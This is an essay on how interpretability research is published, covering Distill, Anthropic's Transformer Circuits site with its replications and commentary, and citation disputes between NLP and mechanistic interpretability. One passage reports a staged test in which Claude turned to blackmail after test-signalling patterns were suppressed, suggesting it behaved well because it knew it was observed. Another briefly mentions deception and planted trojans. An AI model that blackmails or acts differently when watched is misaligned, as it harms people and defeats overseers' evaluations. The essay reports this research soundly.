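# How interpretability research is published: Distill, Transformer Circuits and academic mechanistic interpretability

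## Distill and the argument about research debt

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but nobody writes the rules it follows, so researchers must work out what the numbers compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer these computations, and the name also refers to the community that formed around this aim. NLP interpretability, an older academic field, studies the insides of language models and centres on the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

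A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture. Researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the values its neurons output for a given input. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which would explain why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

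Interpretability findings reach readers by several routes. At a journal, an editor sends a paper to other researchers for peer review and decides whether to publish it. Machine learning conferences also review papers, but to a fixed deadline, and acceptance at a leading conference carries at least as much prestige as a journal article. Non-archival workshops review papers too, but acceptance does not count as formal publication, so the authors can still submit the work to a conference or journal. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server such as arXiv, usually before any review. Self-publication is a broader term for work that researchers or their employer release without an independent editor's decision, either on a preprint server or on their own website.

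Distill was a web journal for machine learning that operated from 2016 to 2021. It was created to give work made for the web the standing of a journal article.

### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at the research group Google Brain, formally launched Distill on March 20, 2017. Olah's blog on deep learning already had a large readership, but he stopped writing for it to co-edit the journal. Michael Nielsen, an adviser to Distill, complained in his launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". He wanted articles that let readers work directly with a model on the page.

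Two days later, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) explained the reasoning behind the project. Programmers take on technical debt when they write software quickly and leave problems for later. Olah and Carter thought research fields ran up a similar debt whenever researchers published an idea and moved on before anyone had properly digested it. The debt can come from poor exposition, or from ideas that are still rough because nobody has found the analogy or language that would make them easy. Fields also get stuck with the first notation somebody chose, which is why physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. Another source is noise, meaning so many hard-to-summarise papers that researchers struggle to tell which ones deserve attention.

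Olah and Carter's central concept is interpretive labour, the energy that people put into explaining an idea or understanding it. The more of it the author does, the less each reader has to do. If explaining an idea takes effort *a* and understanding it takes each reader effort *b*, the total effort for an author with N readers is *a* + *b*N, because the author explains the idea once but every reader has to understand it separately. Olah and Carter applied the same reasoning to a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation and reads N − 1 others, so the effort per person grows as O(*a* + *b*N), where the O means that constant factors are ignored.

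Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author spends 10 hours on a hasty write-up that takes each of 200 readers 5 hours to understand. The total is 10 + 5 × 200 = 1,010 hours. If the author spends 60 hours instead and each reader then needs only 2, the total falls to 60 + 2 × 200 = 460 hours. The extra 50 hours of writing save time overall once there are 17 readers. Now suppose that everyone in a field has 500 hours a year for writing one paper and reading everybody else's. They can read everything in a field of up to 99 people if the papers are hasty, and up to 221 if they are careful. Olah and Carter argued that when a field grows too large to follow, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field fragments.

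The formula is more an argument about incentives than a measurement. Nobody had estimated *a* or *b* for a real field, and the saving depends on how far *b* falls when *a* rises. But the formula does show that the readers benefit while the author loses time, 50 hours in the illustration.

"Research Debt" uses the term research distillation for refining and explaining existing ideas, which is unrelated to training one model on another's outputs. The essay accepts that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but doubts that this is the main reason so few people distil. It argues that good researchers had little reason to take time from getting new results, and that those who did want to distil had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. The underlying problem was that colleagues did not regard an explanation as a real research contribution, even though a good one can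 take as much understanding as the original discovery.

A journal seemed like a way to solve that last problem. Distill's editors complained on its home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, that researchers with unusual work often had to wrap it in a "proxy paper" before anyone would credit them. If an interactive explanation could be a citable, peer-reviewed paper, researchers wouldn't need the proxy. Distill also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations and free software for making articles in its style.

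### How an article got into Distill

Authors wrote their articles as web pages and kept them on GitHub, a site for storing code and tracking changes to it. Distill warned in its guide for authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. Sam Greydanus, who later helped draft the editors' closing essay, described the experience in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020). He reread a textbook, watched a lecture course, and deleted his whole draft and started again a couple of times. He called it "Type 2 fun" and thought it had made him a better researcher.

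Under the policy the editors adopted in 2018, authors had to submit a complete article. An editor first judged whether it seemed to fit the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers with the relevant expertise, and peer review took another one to three months, or longer if the authors were slow to respond. The whole process took place in GitHub "issues", discussion pages that programmers normally use to report bugs. Reviewers used a worksheet to assess whether the article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and its scientific integrity, including whether the broad claims matched the results and whether the authors were open about weaknesses.

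When the editors published an article, they made its repository public, including the reviews. Rejected authors could choose whether to make theirs public. Readers could raise issues with a published article at any time, and if the author failed to address a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin. As the editors pointed out in *Distill Update 2018*, anyone could follow Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique for training models, from its early drafts through the arguments with reviewers to the changes after publication.

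The field was small, so Distill's editors knew many of their authors and were often authors themselves. Editors had to disclose prior relationships with authors, and they could not handle their own papers or any paper on which they could not be objective. In those cases, the other editors appointed an "acting editor" from the relevant research community who had no close ties to the authors, and they named that person publicly if the journal published the article. Before August 2018, they had found acting editors through the journal's steering committee. The newer rule was quicker, but it let a conflicted editor's colleagues choose who would judge that editor's work.

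Distill also tried two formats that few journals had. One was the discussion article, which published several researchers' responses to a disputed paper, along with the original authors' replies. Each response counted as a publication under its writer's name. The best-known discussion, from August 2019, addressed the claim by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, exploit truly predictive patterns and are not mere bugs. It included six comments, some with new experiments, and Ilyas and his colleagues answered each one.

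The other format was the thread, a growing collection of short articles and invited commentary on one subject. It addressed the editors' worry, voiced in 2018, that Distill's high standards might lead authors to hold back early results until they had polished them. The Circuits thread (2020–2021), which Olah and colleagues began after he moved to OpenAI, examined an image-recognition network almost neuron by neuron. For example, they traced how the network combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a detector for cars. The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from this thread, though researchers have since broadened its meaning. Anthropic's site Transformer Circuits is the thread's successor.

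### Success, and a charge of vanity publishing

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers. The editors reported that these had drawn more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar. That would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work. Some articles had notebooks attached that let readers rerun an experiment in the browser. More than 6,000 readers had opened them, about 3% of the people who viewed those articles.

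Distill's editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and helping authors with diagrams and prose could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Reviews had become slow and indecisive, and the editors had not yet awarded the 2018 prize, which had 59 entries, some of them entire lecture series. They responded by dropping the promise of mentoring from the review policy.

Two months earlier, the publishing executive Kent Anderson had raised a different objection in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He suspected that Distill was really a Google house journal. Of the 26 authors he counted across ten articles, 21 worked for Google, as did the editors, and Google owned the web domain. Carter and Olah (2017) had called Distill "an independent organization" in their launch post in *Distill*, but Anderson found no trace of a separate legal entity, and the editors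 and an adviser did not reply to his emails. He guessed that Google kept its distance because publishers carry legal liabilities that platforms avoid, but he had only circumstantial evidence for this. He recommended moving the journal out of Google and giving it a proper editorial board.

Anderson was wrong to write that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, and later that nearly half were. His own breakdown gives six articles to Olah, five to Carter and one to Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his paper appeared. Those 12 author credits belong to three people. The corrected count is still awkward for Distill, because Olah had co-written six of its ten articles.

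A reader commented that IBM and Bell Labs had run house journals too. Anderson agreed, but replied that those journals carried the company's name. The education writer Stephen Downes called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and said that Distill was already taken seriously and that scholarly publishing was what needed to adapt. The citation figures support him on Distill's standing, but they don't show whether a Google editor could comfortably reject a Google paper. That August, the editors announced a rule on acting editors and a plan to recruit more widely. The rule partly addressed this concern, but left the journal's legal relation to Google as unclear as before.

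### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year pause, which became indefinite. *Distill Hiatus* (2021) explains their reasons at length and with unusual frankness.

After four years, Distill's editors no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal, that publishing unusual work in a recognised form would make institutions take it seriously. They now thought that liberal institutions would credit a good interactive article wherever it appeared, and that Distill's name would not sway conservative ones. They also no longer believed that authors mainly lacked a venue. They thought the obstacles were the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. If so, *Research Debt* was right about the labour but too hopeful about what a journal could do to reward it. The editors' views were their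 own impressions, without a survey of hiring committees or authors to support them.

Distill's editors also found that running a journal interfered with mentoring authors, which was their main work behind the scenes and what they did best. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles. An editor who had championed an author for that long still had to accept or reject the article, which both found hard. The help often came too late to change an article's foundations. It could also amount to co-authorship, and some authors offered to credit editors as co-authors, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently and would reinforce the complaint that Distill published its own people.

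That complaint led the editors to turn away several articles by members of their own team because of how publication would look, even though they thought readers would value them. The editors considered these articles among the best things about Distill, since few other people had the skill or enthusiasm to write them. They argued that a structure that makes a public good look like corruption is probably the wrong one. Anderson would presumably have replied that readers need some assurance beyond the editors' good opinion of their own work. The two positions are compatible if the editors publish as authors on a site that doesn't claim to be independent, which is roughly what they later recommended.

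Several volunteers had burned out by then. The editors attributed this to conflicting goals, such as mentoring people and rejecting them, and to standards that nobody could keep up in their spare time. Reviews had become as slow as an ordinary journal's. The editors considered handing Distill over to others, but they preferred to preserve it as it was and worried that keeping it going might discourage someone else from building something better.

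For most articles, the editors now favoured self-publication, which is fast, allows any format and doesn't require a paper to fit a journal's scope. Authors from different institutions who want neutral ground can put up a website for a single paper, as David Ha and his collaborators had done with Distill's free template. The editors also observed that many authors already ask colleagues for comments before submitting, and that this informal review tends to be quicker and more useful than the official kind. Authors are motivated to speed it up, and the reviewers are helping someone they know.

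The editors conceded that peer review can guard against misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce, and that it saves readers time by filtering out weak papers. It also gives junior researchers feedback they may not get otherwise. It can force rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, and double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, may make judgments fairer. But the editors doubted that journals were an efficient way to get these benefits, since most papers have a tiny audience made up of the same people who would review them. They suggested concentrating review on important or controversial papers, because in the discussion articles they had seen reviewers put in orders of magnitude more energy when the work mattered and counted as a contribution.

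The reliance on informal review is the weakest part of the editors' case. It works well for an author with expert friends, but the junior researchers the editors mention are the least likely to have them. Colleagues are also less likely than a rival group to press an unwelcome objection. The essay doesn't propose another way to get expert review to junior researchers or to make sure such objections are raised.

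### Interactive articles in a conventional journal

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has since adopted Distill's format but not its method of editing. TMLR is a peer-reviewed online journal that puts technical correctness ahead of perceived importance. Its editors were already considering interactive papers when it opened for submissions in 2022. They were still testing the feature internally when they wrote their report on 2024, and on November 25, 2025 they announced "Beyond PDF", a web-based submission format that supports interactive figures and video.

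TMLR's review process is conventional. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor assigns at least three reviewers, who do not know the authors' names. Editors are not expected to spend 50 hours redrawing diagrams, so they avoid the conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work. But authors lose the freedom they had at Distill to keep revising in public, because TMLR normally treats an accepted paper as final and allows later changes only in exceptional cases.

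The new format supplies a venue, but by 2021 Distill's editors no longer thought the lack of one was the main obstacle. The labour involved remains, and other researchers are working on that problem. *!nteractivesPub* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps authors add interactive components to a paper. It describes the tool's purpose as redistributing effort between author and reader, in terms similar to Olah and Carter's in 2017.

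It is unclear whether anyone has published in Beyond PDF yet. The August 2026 entries in TMLR's *Accepted papers* link to PDFs, and many also link to code or a video, but none is labeled Beyond PDF. The journal's list of certifications has no category for the format either, so the entries could include an interactive article that isn't labeled as one.

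## How Anthropic publishes and checks its work on Transformer Circuits

Transformer Circuits is the website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published its research since 2021. Its papers look much like Distill articles, with interactive figures, and include a suggested citation that lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. But Anthropic, not an outside editor, decides what to release. Colleagues read the drafts, and for some papers the authors also invite outsiders to comment.

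The site's full papers report finished research, often at a length no conference would allow, and state what each author contributed. Informal notes are shorter and set out an intuition or a line of argument. Anthropic's team also posts *Circuits Updates*, which collect small results and unfinished ideas. In the April 2024 issue, the team asks readers to treat the contents like preliminary findings that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The issue includes a recipe for training sparse autoencoders, an open problem that the team had no time to pursue, summaries of other groups' papers and a job notice. According to the notice, the team had 17 people, in a field with perhaps 50 full-time positions. If that estimate was right, Anthropic employed about a third of the people best qualified to review its work.

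The September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) makes the same request. One item names a colleague, Joshua Batson, as its editor, so the team does some editing in-house. In that item, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee follow up their earlier finding that an English passage and its French translation activate more of the same features in Claude when the passage is longer. This could have been an artefact of their tools, or the model could be building up a fuller understanding as it reads. They compared the first and last sentences of paired paragraphs and found more overlap between the last ones, as the second explanation predicts. The check is useful but too small for a conference paper.

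### Deciding what to release

Olah described Anthropic's release procedure in a forum comment that others were linking to by March 2023. Anthropic doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and difficult cases go through a formal "infohazard" review of whether spreading the information could do harm. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, so outsiders know roughly how the procedure works but not its criteria or how often it stops a paper. The procedure concerns whether a result is safe to release, not whether it is correct.

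Corrections depend on the authors too. In another comment, Olah candidly acknowledged that the team had misunderstood some of the components it studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the site's first major paper, because of a bug in a software library he had written. He had put this on a list of planned corrections to past papers, along with a clarification prompted by an outside reader's example. Someone who read only the paper would not learn of the error until Olah added the correction.

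### Checking *Toy Models of Superposition*

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, is the site's best example of checking without a journal. In it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether superposition occurs in a small network. They made up *n* features, each absent with a set probability, and trained the network to compress them into *m* numbers and then reconstruct them. The network computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a set of constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. When features were usually present, the network kept the *m* most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it stored more than *m* by letting them overlap.

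The authors invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and published the comments at the end of the paper with their replies. They took the idea from Distill's discussion articles. Several commenters had rerun the experiments, writing their own code from the description in an early draft:

- Kshitij Sachan, an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that Redwood had reproduced every plot in the sections on the basic results and on the abrupt onset of superposition, plus one on the geometry of the features. Redwood also found that the onset looks quite different if the network uses another function in place of ReLU.
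- Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the same two sections and added a mathematical result.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots similar to the basic results, the measurements of how features share dimensions, and the sudden jumps during training.

The authors replied to Wu and Mossing that some findings had surprised them, and that the replication made them more confident that a bug in their own code hadn't caused those findings. They had reason to worry about bugs after what happened with the *Mathematical Framework* paper. Conference reviewers seldom rerun a paper's experiments.

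McGrath added an analysis of the smallest interesting case, in which the network compresses two features into one number. He left out the biases and solved for the expected error exactly. The authors already knew that the network could drop one feature or store the two with opposite signs. McGrath found another phase, which occurs when both features are important and usually present. The network then gives them the same weight, about 1/√2, and returns (x₁ + x₂)/2 as its estimate of each, so it can't tell them apart. He called this the "confused feature" regime. His solution also explained a blurry region in the authors' phase diagram.

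A short calculation shows why the network might learn this solution. Suppose both features are always present, equally important and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network keeps one and outputs zero for the other, its average squared error, summed over both features, is 1/3. If it outputs the average of the two features for both, the error is only 1/12. The authors replied that they "hadn't realized" equal weights could be a solution without correlated features. Neither they nor McGrath discussed the effect of the missing biases, which a reviewer might well have asked about. With a bias, the network can output 1/2 for the feature it drops, which also reduces the error to 1/12, so the new phase has no advantage in this example.

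Readers kept adding comments after the paper was published. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student, replicated the results of two sections. Researchers at the company Conjecture reported early tests of sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda contributed a test that could have counted against the paper's assumption that models represent features as directions in their activations. Earlier work on a model trained to play the board game Othello had seemed to show that it did not represent the board this way. Olah had predicted that the directions would appear if researchers looked for a different set of features. Nanda found directions for whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white.

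Readers also pointed out connections to earlier research that the authors had missed. The authors added a list of these to the paper, but said they didn't understand the earlier research deeply enough to review it in detail. The additions improved the paper, but its first readers had already formed an impression of what was new.

The weakness of this process is that the authors chose the first commenters, mostly from a small circle of people interested in the same questions. One of the paper's authors co-wrote one comment, and two others wrote another. Jermyn, who also commented, and Trenton Bricken, who had suggested missing references, were on Anthropic's interpretability team by April 2024. The commenters ran their replications independently, so the results are good evidence that the toy networks behave as described. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear whether large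 language models behave the same way, and the replications are no evidence that they do. Because nobody had the power to reject the paper, no sceptical reviewer could insist on more evidence about real models as a condition of publication.

### Circuit tracing and closed models

Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers from 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, were harder to replicate. Researchers using the method train a "cross-layer transcoder", a second network that imitates part of a language model's computation using features that people can interpret. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how those features influence one another and the answer. In the second paper, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported, for example, that the model plans rhymes before writing a line of poetry. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights,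 the numbers that training produces, so outsiders could not repeat that experiment, but they could train transcoders on models with public weights to see whether the method works there.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied Anthropic's circuit tracing method to GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with public weights. It chose a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting date and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, wrote its own code to build the attribution graph, and displayed it with software that Anthropic had released. It selected the most influential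 features for that one prompt and tested them on about 100 versions with different starting years.

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study, but the match was imperfect. The feature that most strongly supported the answer "18" promoted later years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a general comparison. Goodfire suggested that using a single prompt to choose the features might explain some of these imperfections. It also chose which features to describe based on how clear or interesting they were. The replication supports the method on a small model, but it can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude's poetry.

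### The 2026 global workspace paper

Anthropic made more use of outside comment in July 2026 for Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the "Jacobian lens", a method that takes each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary and finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce it later. The researchers argue that Claude uses these patterns for silent reasoning. They compare this to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised systems at once. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

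Three colleagues helped review the paper, and the authors thank 23 outside readers for feedback on earlier versions. Anthropic published responses from seven of those readers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June. The paper changed partly in response to their questions, and they marked the passages of their commentary that discuss later results. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts, and that a capacity of about 25 concepts seemed too high. Gurnee and colleagues later found that ambiguous inputs do settle quickly into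 one interpretation, and that the 25 concepts amount to about six coherent ideas. The exchange was much like a journal's request for further experiments, except that Gurnee and colleagues could have declined and published anyway.

Nanda, who by then led language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a review and a replication. Anthropic had given him an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He considered the core claims replicated, but the details varied:

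| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping patterns | Weak but positive effect |
| Getting the model to hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding intermediate concepts in multilingual text | Replicated |
| Changing an intermediate step in recalling linked facts | Effective, but changing the answer directly always worked better |
| Planning in poetry, and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

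Nanda thought the failures might come from mistakes by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model. Without Claude's weights, outsiders can't rule out a third explanation, that the original results are less general than they seem. But the replication took little effort. The paper's code and test prompts were public, and Nanda reported that a coding agent given the paper did it "pretty well", though he recommended checking the agent's work. As agents make replication easier, open code and public models become a stronger safeguard than they were in 2022.

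Nanda also questioned one of the paper's safety results. In a staged scenario, Claude never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. Nanda expected that there was some real effect, but pointed out that the intervention might just stop the model from saying such words, which would itself change what it does next. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the objection, although readers of the summary have to open a separate document to find it.

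### Arguments for and against self-publication

Speed is one advantage. Dehaene and Naccache were still sending questions in early June, and the workspace paper appeared on July 6, whereas peer review at Distill could take months. The paper also has more than 90 figures, some of them interactive, which would be hard to fit into a conference paper. The team can also report what didn't work. In its April 2024 update, the team said that an earlier attempt to make models more interpretable by changing their architecture was not the right approach, and that two popular fixes for sparse autoencoders hadn't improved its results.

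One interpretability researcher has argued that Anthropic is probably right not to seek formal publication. In this researcher's view, the biggest drawback of formal publication is having to shape the results and the story around what reviewers like, which is only loosely related to good interpretability research. This matters more than the time spent on formatting, and it is worse if it influences which projects people choose. Another researcher replied that turning a rough preprint into a conference paper may take 10–20% of a project's time, but often makes the writing clearer and the results more rigorous. Both can be right, since Anthropic already puts a lot of effort into presentation. But by skipping formal publication, it gives up pressure from reviewers it didn't choose.

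That pressure matters more because Anthropic is studying its own product. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that from around 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what staff could publish as they commercialised their models. The article doesn't establish that Anthropic suppresses inconvenient findings, but Anthropic has commercial interests too, and outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a result because it was dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing. Even if every paper on the site is correct, the choice of what to publish could give a misleading picture of Claude.

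Publicity adds to the problem. A week after the workspace paper came out, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, joked that Anthropic had read Claude's thoughts "again" and that this time the headlines said it had found consciousness. The workspace paper makes no such claim, and the invited commentary explains at length why the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Peer review might not have prevented the headlines, but an independent editor could have required that the paper address Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment before publication.

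## Academic mechanistic interpretability and the dispute over citation

When Anthropic launched Transformer Circuits in 2021, academics had been publishing peer-reviewed studies of the insides of language models for about five years. Some came to think the newcomers were rediscovering old results without citing them. Citations matter to academics' careers, but the dispute is also about wasted effort, since researchers who miss earlier work may repeat it, along with mistakes others have already corrected.

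### Two communities

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history of this community and of the mechanistic one that developed alongside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from NLP, and some of the precedents they list are their own papers.

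Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Olah chose the term to set his work on circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted these maps, and one told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Circuits were a new approach in vision, but when Olah's team turned to language models in 2021, others in that field already had similar aims and methods. Machine learning researchers could easily overlook that field. Saphra had found that over three times as many papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020 cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

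Many people who joined the mechanistic community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely posted them as preprints. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken academics' absence for a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know these discussions were happening.

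### Whether to publish at all

Some mechanistic researchers also doubted that they should publish. In a 2023 article, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined the worry that their field's findings might advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the article as an example of advocacy against publication, but Hobbhahn and Chan thought the decision depended on the project. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

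Hobbhahn and Chan's main evidence of harm was that two papers on improving models had named Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help the model repeat what came next, so that after "ABABA" it predicts "B". Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had otherwise contributed very little to capabilities, but they expected the risk to rise as the research became more useful. But publishing brings collaborators, criticism and legitimacy, and academics need it for their careers. They ranked the options by reach, from a private document to a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper. A wider audience would give authors more academic credit, but more of the readers would be trying to make models more capable.

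The researchers they consulted disagreed. Nanda argued that if a project was harmful to publish, its authors should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that included academics, and thought newcomers worried about the issue far too much. Another researcher admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought publishing it had been harmful, because improving models seemed easier than understanding them and had more people working on it. Nanda replied that such work could draw many researchers into interpretability. Two papers are weak evidence for either side. Withholding work clearly makes citation worse, though, because outsiders can't point out a missing reference in a paper they have never seen.

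### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 many researchers were unsure what made interpretability mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. Work on induction heads qualifies, but a study that only finds a correlation between activations and a grammatical category does not.
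- **Broad technical:** any research on a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic community.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. This definition would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the account of induction heads, which explains only part of the path.

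In practice, the cultural meanings often prevail. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network". In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. If the label depends on who wrote a paper, two papers that use the same method can end up in separate literatures.

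### The charge of rediscovery

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised his own community for neglecting existing research. He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He and his colleagues had recently written a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, which had 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, and the safety community accounted for a significant part of the work in only four.

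Casper's most detailed example was superposition. Other researchers had been studying "entangled" representations, in which neurons mix several concepts, since at least 2012. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" in work on the embeddings of words with several meanings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Olah and colleagues' first Circuits article, in 2020, mentioned the literature on disentangling representations but cited none of it. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic's later discussion of related work was much more thorough, but he thought another Anthropic paper from 2022 made its technique look newer than it was. The technique made neurons in a layer compete with one another, and the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of this idea in 2012.

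Casper also criticised a paper on detecting when a model says something false. The paper used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, but didn't discuss existing research on probes. He drew looser comparisons too, arguing that finding a circuit was much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. He also thought that detecting deception was almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that somebody plants in a model by tampering with its training data.

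Several commenters agreed with him, and one gave another example. This commenter thought the safety researchers who had developed causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of a network, were neglecting closely related work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. Others objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the overlap with program synthesis, and that deception was a fuzzier category than trojans. One argued that reframing old ideas is valuable.

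The objections to the looser comparisons are fair, because two problems can be alike without either group having repeated the other's results. The superposition example is stronger, because researchers had already used some of the same words for a closely related phenomenon. The argument for reframing also has some force. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter complained that fields get stuck with poor notation, and a new vocabulary can make an idea easier to understand. But an author who renames an old idea needs to mention the old name so that readers can find the earlier work.

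Saphra and Wiegreffe collected similar complaints that NLP researchers had made on social media. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi pointed to a 2014 precedent for one finding and thought the ability it described was probably not new. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community rediscover certain geometric structures. Michael Saxon blamed researchers who ignored ACL papers, but he also blamed ACL rules that made it harder for junior researchers to post and publicise preprints.

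These short posts don't compare the old and new results in detail. The paper criticised in one of them also shows how unclear the label "mechanistic" is. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of relevant work. The organisers of the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held at the 2024 ICML machine learning conference, listed that paper's approach as a "non-mechanistic" baseline. Belinkov's complaint is therefore a criticism of the mechanistic community only if "mechanistic" is used in its cultural sense.

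### Who got the credit for activation patching

Activation patching is a good test of the charge because its history is easy to trace. Researchers use it to find which parts of a model matter for an answer. They run the model three times:

1. They give it a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. They give it a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
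3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run makes "Paris" more likely than the second did, that component probably helps produce the answer. One simple measure of its effect is the probability of "Paris" in the third run minus the probability in the second.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis to study gender bias in language models. They treated neurons and attention heads (which move information between words) as intermediate causes between the input and the output. Geiger and colleagues published related work at BlackboxNLP the same year.

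Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the approach to 1,000 factual statements. They added random noise to the subject of each sentence, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one internal state, in a middle layer at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They credited Vig and colleagues for the underlying analysis, and Belinkov co-wrote both papers.

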